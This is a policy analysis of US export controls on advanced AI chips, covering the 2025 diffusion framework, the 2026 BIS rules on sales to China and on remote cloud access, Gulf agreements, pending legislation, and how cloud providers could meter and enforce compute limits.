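The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that BIS wrote the rule without formally consulting the industry and relied on inaccurate data. The record mostly supports the complaint about consultation. BIS said it had worked for a year with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and technical experts, but it did not publish a draft for comment. US law allows agencies to skip that step for export controls. BIS invited comments and delayed compliance by 120 days, but by then it had already designed and published the rule.

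Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) cites news reports that Biden officials had consulted the incoming Trump team. The consultation may have made the rule seem more likely to survive, but it did not help chipmakers, who knew more about orders and production.

The complaint about data is harder to judge because the association offered few figures of its own. It reported that some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP in two years, which suggests that fixed TPP limits would soon have affected ordinary sales. Its claim that the rule would cover consumer products such as gaming hardware was overstated, because a separate exception let companies ship most chips not meant for data centers without a license, except to countries of concern.

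Another BIS rule from the same week counted unfinished chips made with modern processes as advanced AI chips unless the manufacturer could show otherwise. The association warned that under this rule the same piece of silicon could use up quota each time it crossed a border for cutting, packaging or testing, so a country with large packaging plants might exceed its limit without gaining any computing power.

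The framework's manufacturing exception prevented much of this double counting, since shipments under it did not count toward the quotas. But Perkins Coie reports that BIS narrowed the exception a day after publishing the framework, so that for some important categories it covered only chips from approved or authorized designers. The association added that repair work did not qualify. Double counting was therefore a flaw, but it affected fewer shipments than the association implied.

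The association also doubted that BIS had the staff to run the system. BIS had estimated that the framework would add only 800 submissions, even though it covered most of the world and had separate rules for each country, company and quarter.

### The warning that partners would turn elsewhere

CSIS worried most that middle-tier countries would gradually reduce their dependence on the United States. They could not replace Nvidia's best chips soon, and CSIS did not expect Chinese suppliers to fill the gap in the short term. But several countries might jointly develop cheaper chips that were good enough for common uses, perhaps with RISC-V, an open chip design. They might also pool their quotas or build on freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese.

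The framework gave middle-tier developers an extra reason to publish their models. BIS controlled exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not of models that anyone could download. CSIS admits that few middle-tier developers had enough chips to train a model of that size, and that a cloud provider could not be sure a customer would publish the model. The incentive to publish would therefore have been weak during the three years the quotas covered.

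The warning about resentment is more plausible. Countries that would never have used 50,000 chips might still object to a rule that deliberately kept them a generation behind. It is much less certain that they would have spent billions on alternatives. CSIS was reasoning from China's response to earlier US sanctions, but China had been cut off from far more than the middle tier was.

### Non-enforcement and removal

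Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that on May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it planned to withdraw the framework, and that the Commerce Department official in charge of the agency told staff not to enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The administration had dropped the quotas but was still trying to keep other countries from adopting Chinese hardware. The department also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

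Morrison Foerster notes that the decision followed protests from industry and American partners and allies. The protests may have contributed, but the new administration was also removing other Biden-era AI rules. CSIS had predicted that Trump would probably keep and expand the framework because it offered a way to pressure other countries.

Replacing the framework took much longer than the announcement suggested. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of the framework, including the country quotas, and introduced limits that depend on the customer's home country. It kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

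BIS never refused a license because a country had used up its quota, so there is no evidence on whether the quotas would have reduced smuggling or whether a country that ran out of chips would have turned to another supplier. The protests show how governments and companies reacted to a published ranking before any country had run short of chips. A government could avoid some of that reaction by agreeing with its allies on the criteria for moving up a tier, then publishing them.

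Timing also matters for a quota meant to last several years. BIS published three years of limits in the last week of one administration, which gave the next administration four months to cancel them before anyone had to comply. Data centers take years to plan and pay for, so companies had good reason to wait and see whether the limits would stay in force.

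## Limits by the customer's home country: the US rules of 2026

The 2025 framework checked who owned a buyer, but its quotas depended mainly on which country the chips would be in. BIS's two rules of 2026 depend much more on who will use the chips. In January, BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China, and in November it limited how much compute data centers in other countries can rent to Chinese companies without a license. A Norwegian data center can now buy any number of American AI chips to serve Norwegian customers, but it needs a BIS license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

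### Selling chips to China

Before 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under the rule of January 15, it considers an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gives the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples of such chips. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, so BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to sell it.

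The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore can't design a new chip to fit just below the limits, as it did with the H800 after the 2022 controls.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that:

- the United States has enough of the product, so the sale will not delay any American order
- making the chips for China will not use factory capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips
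- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States for use there
- the Chinese buyer will check its own customers and keep unauthorized users from renting the chips
- an independent American laboratory will confirm the chips' performance before they leave, by testing a sample that it chooses itself

Although the rule is about physical sales of chips, it also requires the exporter to list the buyer's remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

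The easier review applies only to chips that leave the United States for users in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips already abroad and for Chinese companies' sites outside China. ByteDance may therefore have a better chance of buying H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Malaysia. This seems backward if the aim is to keep chips where US officials can watch them. BIS may have written the rule this way because a sale direct from the United States lets the laboratory test the chips and the exporter count them before they leave.

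BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. Outsiders can't easily learn how many it has approved, because US law makes export license applications confidential. Approval does not guarantee a shipment, since Beijing has put its own conditions on imports. Tang and Tran's estimate of just under 1 million H200s is therefore an upper limit on sales. That many chips would have a combined TPP of almost 15.8 billion, nearly 20 times the quota that the 2025 framework would have given India or Poland for three years.

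*BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier covering 2025 and the first half of 2026, finds that the government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly to address national security concerns. The January rule fits that description because under it the government decides each sale separately and can approve more sales when relations with Beijing improve.

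### Limits set as a percentage

The 50% condition sets a limit that rises with US shipments, not a fixed number of chips. If a company has shipped 800,000 of a certain chip for use in the United States, it may ship up to 400,000 to China, which would give China a third of the two countries' combined total. Each product has its own limit, so China's total also depends on how many different chips qualify. A chip designed only for China would have no US shipments, so its limit would be zero.

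A percentage limit adjusts to the market without action by officials, but it can respond to the wrong changes. As American customers move from H200s to B200s, American shipments of the H200 will slow, and so will growth in the number that China may buy. But the limit will not fall if the government counts every H200 shipped since the chip's launch. BIS's summary of the condition compares total shipments and does not specify a period.

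Shortly before the November rule, Nvidia reportedly set its own percentage limit, telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Providers complained that this would hurt their business.

Nscale, the British provider that rented B200s in Norway to a ByteDance subsidiary, would have failed the test in 2025, when that customer supplied 73% of its revenue. If all its other customers were non-Chinese, then to pass, for every $100 of its 2025 revenue, Nscale would have had to cut the ByteDance business from $73 to about $26 or raise its other revenue from $27 to $76.

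The limit is loose for a large provider. A company with revenue of $1 billion could earn $490 million from Chinese customers and stay within it. At $2.65 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 21,000 H100s running all year, with a combined TPP 28 times the threshold in the November rule. A provider could also lower the Chinese share of its revenue by giving Chinese customers a discount, without reducing the number of chips they use.

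| Limit | What it compares | How a company can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule, 50% | Units of a chip shipped to China and Macau, against units shipped for use in the United States | Sell more of that chip in the United States |
| Nvidia's reported requirement, 49% | Revenue from Chinese customers, against the provider's total revenue | Win more customers elsewhere |
| 2025 framework, 7% | An approved company's AI computing power in one middle-tier country, against its worldwide total | Build more data centers elsewhere |

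A percentage limit suits a government that wants to keep a lead over a rival, because the rival's allowance grows only when someone else's use grows. It is a poor way to hold the rival to a fixed level, because the allowance has no fixed maximum.

### How the November rule works

The rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to interpret the rule and decide on the applications.

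The government issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. This lets an agency skip much of the normal process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can submit comments until January 19, 2027.

A transaction needs a license under the rule's main control if it meets all of these conditions:

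1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a server that contains one, or certain related software or technology.
2. Someone exports it, ships it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country.
3. That person knows that the item will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from a country of concern. A company counts if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in such a country.
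4. The companies will use the compute for something other than commercial recommender systems.

Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 5,000 H100s and has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them (15.8 million TPP) to a Chinese AI developer. A seller that knows about the agreement needs a license. BIS describes the control as covering items bound for a data center that serves such customers, so the license would probably have to cover all 5,000 chips. The Chinese contract could therefore delay the whole delivery, even though most of the chips are for Japanese customers.

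If the Japanese company finds the Chinese customer a year after delivery, the seller has done nothing wrong. The Japanese company has to apply, because the change in how it uses the chips counts as a new transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale, for example because it bought them secondhand.

The regulations normally exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts. That exemption does not apply here, so a server assembled in Taiwan falls under the same rules as the American chips inside it.

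How these limits apply depends on what the seller or data center knows. Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. BIS also expects sellers and data centers to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This inquiry is broader than the license test, because a data center is expected to find out about a 20% Chinese stake in a Swedish company even though that stake does not make the company Chinese under the rule.

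Since November 2023, BIS has applied the ultimate-parent test to companies that buy chips, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts. BIS restated the test in May 2026, and the newer November rule extends it to companies that rent chips.

The exemption for recommender systems requires the customer to use the compute exclusively for that purpose and comes with reporting duties, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A customer that also trained a language model on the same chips would not qualify.

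### Linked data centers and shared thresholds

Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites that their operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies already run their sites this way, because customers want their service to continue when one building loses power. Such a company might have to add up Chinese customers' use across its linked sites. If 20 sites each had 50 H100s for Chinese customers, the total would be 1,000 chips, which exceeds the threshold.

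Two competing providers would not normally share workloads, so their sites would probably not count as linked. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. No provider would exceed 12 million TPP, but the customer would have 7,500 chips, or 119 million TPP. The chips would be much more useful for answering users' questions than for training one large model.

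It is less clear whether several Chinese customers at one data center share the threshold. Suppose the data center rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Each company has 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, the data center needs no license, even if it signs up 50 more customers of the same size. If the threshold applies to their combined total, the second contract triggers the license requirement.

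Law firms use different words for the recipients of computing power under the rule. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". BIS uses both terms in its introduction to the rule.

The combined reading seems more likely. The license requirement depends on what the data center provides, and a separate threshold for each customer would let a single large site serve an unlimited number of Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider keeping compute for customers from countries of concern separate from the rest, which treats those customers as one group. But the singular wording gives a data center a reasonable argument for the per-customer reading. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will add up the compute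 it provides to all its Chinese customers.

### Whether 12,000,000 is a sensible number

BIS justifies the control in general terms, as a limit on computing power sufficient to train or run advanced models. The threshold is low compared with what the largest developers use. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 758 H100s would need a little over four months to match the training of DeepSeek-V3, but more than 50 years to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold at one site can therefore train a model that would have been impressive in late 2024, but not one near the 2026 frontier.

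The threshold leaves more room for running models. The same 758 chips could produce roughly 130 billion tokens a day with a 100-billion-parameter model if they reached the same utilization. That is enough for a substantial commercial product, though limits on memory bandwidth would probably reduce the figure in practice.

The 2025 framework's exception for small orders would have let one customer outside the countries of concern buy 26,900,000 TPP every year. The new threshold is less than half as large, which is reasonable for customers the government wants to restrict, particularly since it limits capacity and doesn't let them accumulate chips at the same site from year to year.

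The Chinese deals that prompted the rule were far larger than the threshold. In the biggest, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*, ByteDance was to use about 36,000 B200s through a Malaysian cloud operator, which is 108 times the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had remote access to about 2,300 leading chips, which would total three times the threshold even if they were only H100s. A limit several times as high would still have covered both deals and spared smaller customers and their providers some applications.

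### Services that existed before the rule

Some data centers were already renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. They have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS also gave shipments already on their way about a month to arrive.

Losing future supply may be worse than a fine for a provider that expects to keep buying American chips. The threat is weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs, at least until it wants the next generation.

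Morrison Foerster thinks BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether these earlier services were lawful. Providers had reason to believe they were, since BIS had told companies in its 2009 and 2014 opinions that renting out computing capacity was not an export. A government that changes its position like this risks a court challenge if it also tries to punish past conduct, but it has a stronger case for limiting what providers do from now on.

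The 90 days may also be too short. BIS has to review each application individually, and it was short of staff before the rule. If it has not decided by February 17, a provider will have to cut off a customer that BIS might have approved in March.

### Five countries with a license requirement

The same rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

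The license requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that such companies must also meet reporting requirements to qualify. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a license, but a Malaysian or Japanese competitor cannot, even though Japan is a close US ally.

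BIS has some reason to be concerned about these places. Besides ByteDance's deal in Malaysia, Johnson describes US scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made about $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. But the rule treats an honest Brazilian hospital the same way as a shell company. Because BIS also removed the 2025 exception for small orders, the hospital now appears to need a license for even a few chips.

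The rule also affects companies that design their own chips. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that certain designs are for AI data centers, and the rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Without this change, a company that could not rent or buy Nvidia chips might have ordered chips of its own design from a foreign factory.

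### Where allies now stand

BIS ended the worldwide license requirement, and with it the ranking of allies that had offended Poland and the Baltic states. Norwegian, Japanese and Polish companies can now buy chips for use at home on the same terms, without a license, as long as they do not provide too much compute to companies from countries of concern.

BIS restored an older license requirement for several groups of countries. These include much of the Middle East and Central Asia, as well as the countries under a US arms embargo. The table shows how the 2026 rules treat some typical cases:

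| Transaction | License needed? | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| A Polish company buys B200s for Polish customers | No | – |
| An American company buys B200s for its own data center in Malaysia | No, with reporting | – |
| A Japanese company buys B200s for its own data center in Malaysia | Yes | On the application |
| A Saudi company buys B200s for use in Saudi Arabia | Yes | On the application |
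| A data center in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | Case by case |
| A Chinese company's Norwegian subsidiary buys 1,000 H100s | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company imports 1,000 H200s from the United States to Shanghai | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| A Chinese company imports 1,000 B200s to Shanghai | Yes | Presumption of denial |

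Renting compute in Norway gets a more lenient review than buying it there, which makes sense because the provider can still cut off a customer that breaks its promises.

Allies have less certainty under the new position than they appear to have in the table. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Norway has no numerical limit to plan around, but it could lose its easy access if its data centers repeatedly served Chinese customers without licenses. BIS has told the five restricted countries that they are risky, but their governments would have a much better reason to police resellers if it published the steps for getting off the list.

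A limit based on the customer's home country requires less information about governments and much more about companies. Under the tier system, an exporter could look up a country such as Poland in a table. Now it has to find out who will rent the chips, who owns those renters and how much each will use.

### Agreements with Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want far more chips than individual applications would normally provide, so their governments have negotiated with Washington directly. Press reports in May 2025 described a draft agreement that would set a country quota for the Emirates of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Within it was a smaller quota for local companies, which would give a fifth of the chips to G42, an Emirati AI company. The rest would go to American companies building data centers in the Emirates.

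In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The GB300 uses the same generation of chip as the B300 server. At 54,000 TPP per chip, each company's allowance is about 1.9 billion TPP. The 2025 framework would have allowed all the unapproved companies in a middle-tier country a combined 790 million TPP over three years.

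The Trump administration dropped the framework's published quotas, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that the administration has kept many of the framework's conditions in such agreements, including stricter controls and KYC checks in return for more TPP.

Negotiated quotas can fit each country's plans, which a single limit for both Luxembourg and India could not. They also let the United States ask for something in return. But they favor governments with money and access to the White House. Thailand may have equally good safeguards but no comparable investment to offer. Also, if G42's promises aren't public, neither Congress nor another country seeking the same treatment can tell whether the conditions are strict or enforced.

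### Bills before Congress

The November rule restricts the chips that go into data centers because BIS's legal authority covers exports and transfers of goods but does not clearly cover renting them. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act. It would give BIS power over foreign users' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

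Under the bill, BIS could regulate the rental of chips wherever they were. This would matter most for data centers in the United States. BIS describes its November rule as dealing with foreign data centers, and a chip that goes from an American factory to Virginia has never left the country. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips in Virginia therefore probably falls outside the rule.

The bill's effect would depend on its definitions. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy research group IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly and recommends a broader definition. A narrow definition could leave open the gap the bill is meant to close, because providers would have a reason to offer the same compute under a different kind of contract.

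Other proposals go beyond renting. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China in advance, much as it reviews foreign arms sales. This review would make the January rule's case-by-case approvals slower and more public. The Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act would let BIS control exports of AI systems as well as chips. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that this bill and the one on remote access would probably hold back foreign adversaries but also limit AI development in the United States, so lawmakers should weigh both effects.

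The administration has already restricted finished AI models once without such a law. In 2026 it limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. If finished models can do AI research, limits on rented chips alone will still let rivals benefit from American compute by using those models.

### The case for and against the November rule

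Supporters think the rule makes the limits on renting chips consistent with those on buying them. The Carnegie Endowment calls the cloud a "largely unregulated channel" for computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

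There is a strong argument for treating buying and renting chips alike, but the US government has not done so consistently. As early as February, Tang and Tran thought that reopening H200 sales while Congress considered limits on cloud access sent mixed signals. Under the current rules, China may be able to import hundreds of thousands of H200s, which the United States will find hard to monitor, while a Norwegian provider needs a license to rent 758 of the same chips to a single Chinese customer. A government could defend this difference if it refused most H200 applications, or if its main worry was access to B200s. But if the main worry was B200s, a threshold that counted only chips too advanced to sell to China would fit the aim better.

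Critics doubt that the restrictions will reduce compute use. Before the rule appeared, the technology site Gear Live outlined their argument that customers whom American providers turn away will go to Huawei Cloud or Alibaba Cloud. It cites Charles Mok, who warned in *The Diplomat* that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries toward Chinese technology.

This objection is weaker for Chinese customers because China is short of chips. Mok's warning about third countries is more serious, and it applies best to the five countries with the new license requirement. A Thai bank that has to wait months for American chips may settle for slower Chinese ones. The threshold spares providers in Norway or Japan most of this trouble, since they can serve small Chinese customers without applying for anything.

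EconoTimes reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, but did not name any. The United States depends on China for many goods, so retaliation could hurt companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### Early effects

The rule was just over two weeks old in early December 2026, and BIS's deadline for existing services had not yet passed. The best early figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm had tracked $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule. At $2.65 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 180,000 H100s for three years.

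This suggests that providers took the rule seriously, but the total does not measure how much compute China has lost. It combines canceled deals with delayed ones, which could resume once BIS grants licenses. Some customers may also find other chips.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models inside China and run them in other countries. The rule's threshold gives them a reason to do so. Training one large model requires thousands of connected chips, which would exceed 12,000,000 TPP, whereas a company can answer users' questions from many small, unconnected sites that each stay below that limit. Chinese developers would still need enough chips at home, and SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That equals about 1.1 million H100s, assuming each uses 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling. If the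 estimate is right, China already has more restricted chips than the January rule would let it buy, and the November rule does not affect them.

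## Measuring use and enforcing the limit

A Norwegian cloud company with 200 customers can't tell whether it needs a BIS license until it knows which customers have Chinese owners and how many chips those customers use. Banks face a similar task when they look for money laundering, and the main proposals for enforcing compute limits borrow from banking rules.

### Know-your-customer checks for cloud providers

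In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone renting very large amounts of compute. American providers had no such obligation at the time, although Microsoft had already suggested one. The proposed threshold was roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of customers could reach.

They opposed cutting off Chinese customers altogether, because those customers might move to providers that the United States could not monitor. Instead, they wanted to require a license for above-threshold sales to companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign companies and people under extra export restrictions.

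Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compared how much control a government has over chips that companies sell abroad and chips that they rent out:

| What the government wants to control | Chips sold abroad | Chips rented through the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Which country gets access | Only the first destination | Providers can block countries if they check their users |
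| Who uses the chips | Only the first buyer | Providers can recheck users at any time |
| What the chips do | No control after the sale | Providers know how much compute each customer uses, which indicates the size of the project |
| Whether use continues | No control after the sale | Providers can reduce or stop it |

The comparison is mostly right, but stopping a customer's access does not undo the training the customer has already completed. A developer that loses access in the ninth month of a training run may have downloaded a copy of the partly trained model and could finish training it elsewhere.

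The US government has also tried to gain some control over chips after they are sold. Its January 2026 rule makes Chinese buyers screen their customers for users on US prohibited lists and for ties to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But BIS has to rely largely on the buyer's word, because American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

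Heim and colleagues expanded the idea in 2024. They described cloud providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as airlines check passengers' identities and stop some from boarding. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them and cut off those who break the rules. Several of the largest providers also develop AI or have close partnerships with developers, so Google, for example, would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues would therefore treat a company's use of its own chips the same way as a customer's use.

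In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training certain large models. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump took office and revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in 2021, so the department could still have required them, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

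The Bureau of Industry and Security has since introduced customer checks through its chip controls. The 2025 framework listed a warning sign for cloud providers, reproduced in the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule*. The sign was training a very large model for a customer from outside the allied countries, because the finished model might then go somewhere that required a license. The November 2026 rule replaced this with a requirement that data centers investigate who owns their customers.

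Egan and Heim wanted to identify every very large customer, including American ones. The new duty is narrower in this respect, because BIS is looking for customers from countries of concern. A government that wants notice of dangerous training would still need their broader proposal.

### From the first order to a suspended account

Suppose a government limits each corporate group to 1.2 million H100-hours a year. Adapting Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider could enforce the limit as follows:

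1. **Identify the customer.** The provider collects the company's registration documents, tax number and list of directors. It also collects the name, nationality and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. It checks these details against government registers.
2. **Meter the use.** The billing system records the hours and the type of chip, and converts them into H100-hours.
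3. **Add up related accounts.** The provider combines all accounts with the same ultimate parent and looks for customers who have split their use.
4. **Warn.** Staff and the customer get a warning at 50% of the limit and another at 80%.
5. **Report.** The provider tells the government about customers that match a high-risk profile, for example because nobody can explain where their money comes from.
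6. **Refuse or suspend.** At the limit, the provider stops the service unless the customer has permission to continue.

Egan and Heim expected the ownership checks to be fairly easy because the United States was about to require companies to report their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers have to rely more on documents from customers. Banks also collect ownership information, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the Treasury's financial crimes agency has proposed new requirements on how often they do so.

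Warnings at 50% and 80% of the yearly limit can come too late. A customer running 500 H100s triggers them on days 50 and 80 and reaches the limit on day 100, which leaves 20 days to investigate after the second warning. A customer running 2,000 leaves only five. Tracing an owner through several foreign companies can take longer than that, so the provider should check large customers before giving them any chips.

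A customer may exceed a capacity limit without warning, because one order can take it from zero chips to 1,000. The provider therefore has to compare each order with the limit before accepting it. Large orders are easy to notice. Heim and Egan reported in 2023 that a customer usually had to negotiate with the provider to get more than 512 AI chips.

They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers would be far below or far above the threshold. That was plausible for a threshold near the size of the world's largest training runs. The November 2026 rule sets a much lower threshold, and many ordinary companies might rent enough chips to approach it, so providers will probably have to investigate more borderline cases.

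Heim and colleagues call suspending an account "highly feasible" because providers already control who can use their machines. Blocking one particular model is much harder, since the provider usually can't see which model a customer is running. A provider can also take milder steps, such as refusing a customer additional chips while it investigates. This would be a sensible first response if the customer's service supports a hospital, where a mistaken suspension could do a lot of harm.

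### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies to find out what data they hold:

| Information | Do providers have it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details and internet address | Yes | Often |
| Type of chips and hours rented | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but the job would probably run more slowly |
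| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| The customer's code and data | Usually not | – |

The amount of compute is therefore the most reliable information, and the user's identity is the least reliable. This suits a limit on total use, but a limit that applies only to Chinese companies depends heavily on identifying the user.

Billing records give an upper bound on the size of a training run. A customer that paid for enough hours to perform 10^25 FLOP cannot have performed more with that provider, but it may have trained ten smaller models instead of one large one. Egan and Heim note that development can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because researchers repeatedly test and revise the model.

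Network traffic can help distinguish training from inference. During training, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular pattern, and little of the traffic leaves the cluster. A model that serves the public sends answers to many internet addresses, and its traffic often drops at night. A provider can observe these patterns without reading the customer's data.

These signs are less reliable for post-training, because its activity inside the cluster can look like inference. A lack of outside users could still indicate training, but a company that uses a model to write synthetic data or analyze its own files would produce similar traffic.

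Software can combine several of these signs. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI jobs of ten model types with 95% accuracy, using data from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. They caution that researchers ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify, particularly if the customers were trying to hide something.

Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs are prohibited training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 of the 20 prohibited runs and 49 of the 980 permitted jobs, so almost three-quarters of the flagged jobs would be permitted. A provider could use such software to decide which customers to question, but should not suspend them because of a flag alone.

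Providers can also ask customers to declare the purpose of a job and then check whether the traffic fits. In future, they might use confidential computing, in which the chip hides the customer's data even from the provider but could certify some facts about the job, such as which model it ran. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this kind of certification still needed development. Until it works at scale, confidential computing mainly makes it harder for providers to check how customers use their compute.

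### Adding up use across providers

The main gap in current enforcement is that no agency adds up what a customer rents from competing providers.

Suppose a government limits each corporate group to 12,000,000 TPP in total, and a company rents 400 H100s from each of three providers. Each provider sees 6.3 million TPP, although the company has 19.0 million. A government could try to detect this in three ways:

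| Method | How it works | What happens to this company |
|---|---|---|
| Central register | Every provider reports its large customers to an agency, which adds up the totals | The agency finds the excess after the next reports |
| Mutual reporting | Providers compare lists of customers near the limit | They find the company if the lists start at 50% of the limit, but not if they start at 80% |
| A license the customer carries | The customer gets one allowance, and each provider deducts what it supplies | The second provider can supply only 357 chips, and the third can supply none |

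**A central register** gives the most complete total. Heim and Egan proposed a modest version in which American providers would report every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese contracts might mean that companies were splitting their orders. But regional totals can't show whether a particular company is over its limit, and a company could finish a training run between two reports. A register used to enforce company limits would need to list each customer's name and ultimate parent company, and be updated more often.

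AI developers would object that the register reveals their plans. A competitor who learned that a company had just rented 50,000 chips could guess that the company was about to train a large model. Hackers would also have reason to attack the register. The agency can reduce these risks by collecting only chip totals and ownership details, never code or data, and by telling providers only whether a customer may have more chips. Some risk would remain because the totals themselves are valuable.

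Foreign customers may not want a US agency to hold this information either. Their own governments could run national registers and share only the totals for companies from countries of concern. This would expose less data about a Norwegian company, for example, but it would work only if all the governments identified ultimate parent companies the same way.

**Mutual reporting** avoids a government database, but competitors who exchange customer lists may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what providers may share, as it has done for information about cyberattacks. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

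In one version of the technique, each provider turns its customers' names into numbers and scrambles them with a secret key. The providers then exchange lists and scramble each other's numbers with their own keys. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so a customer of both providers appears as the same number on both lists, while the other names stay unreadable. The providers should use the name of each customer's ultimate parent, since two subsidiaries with different names would not match.

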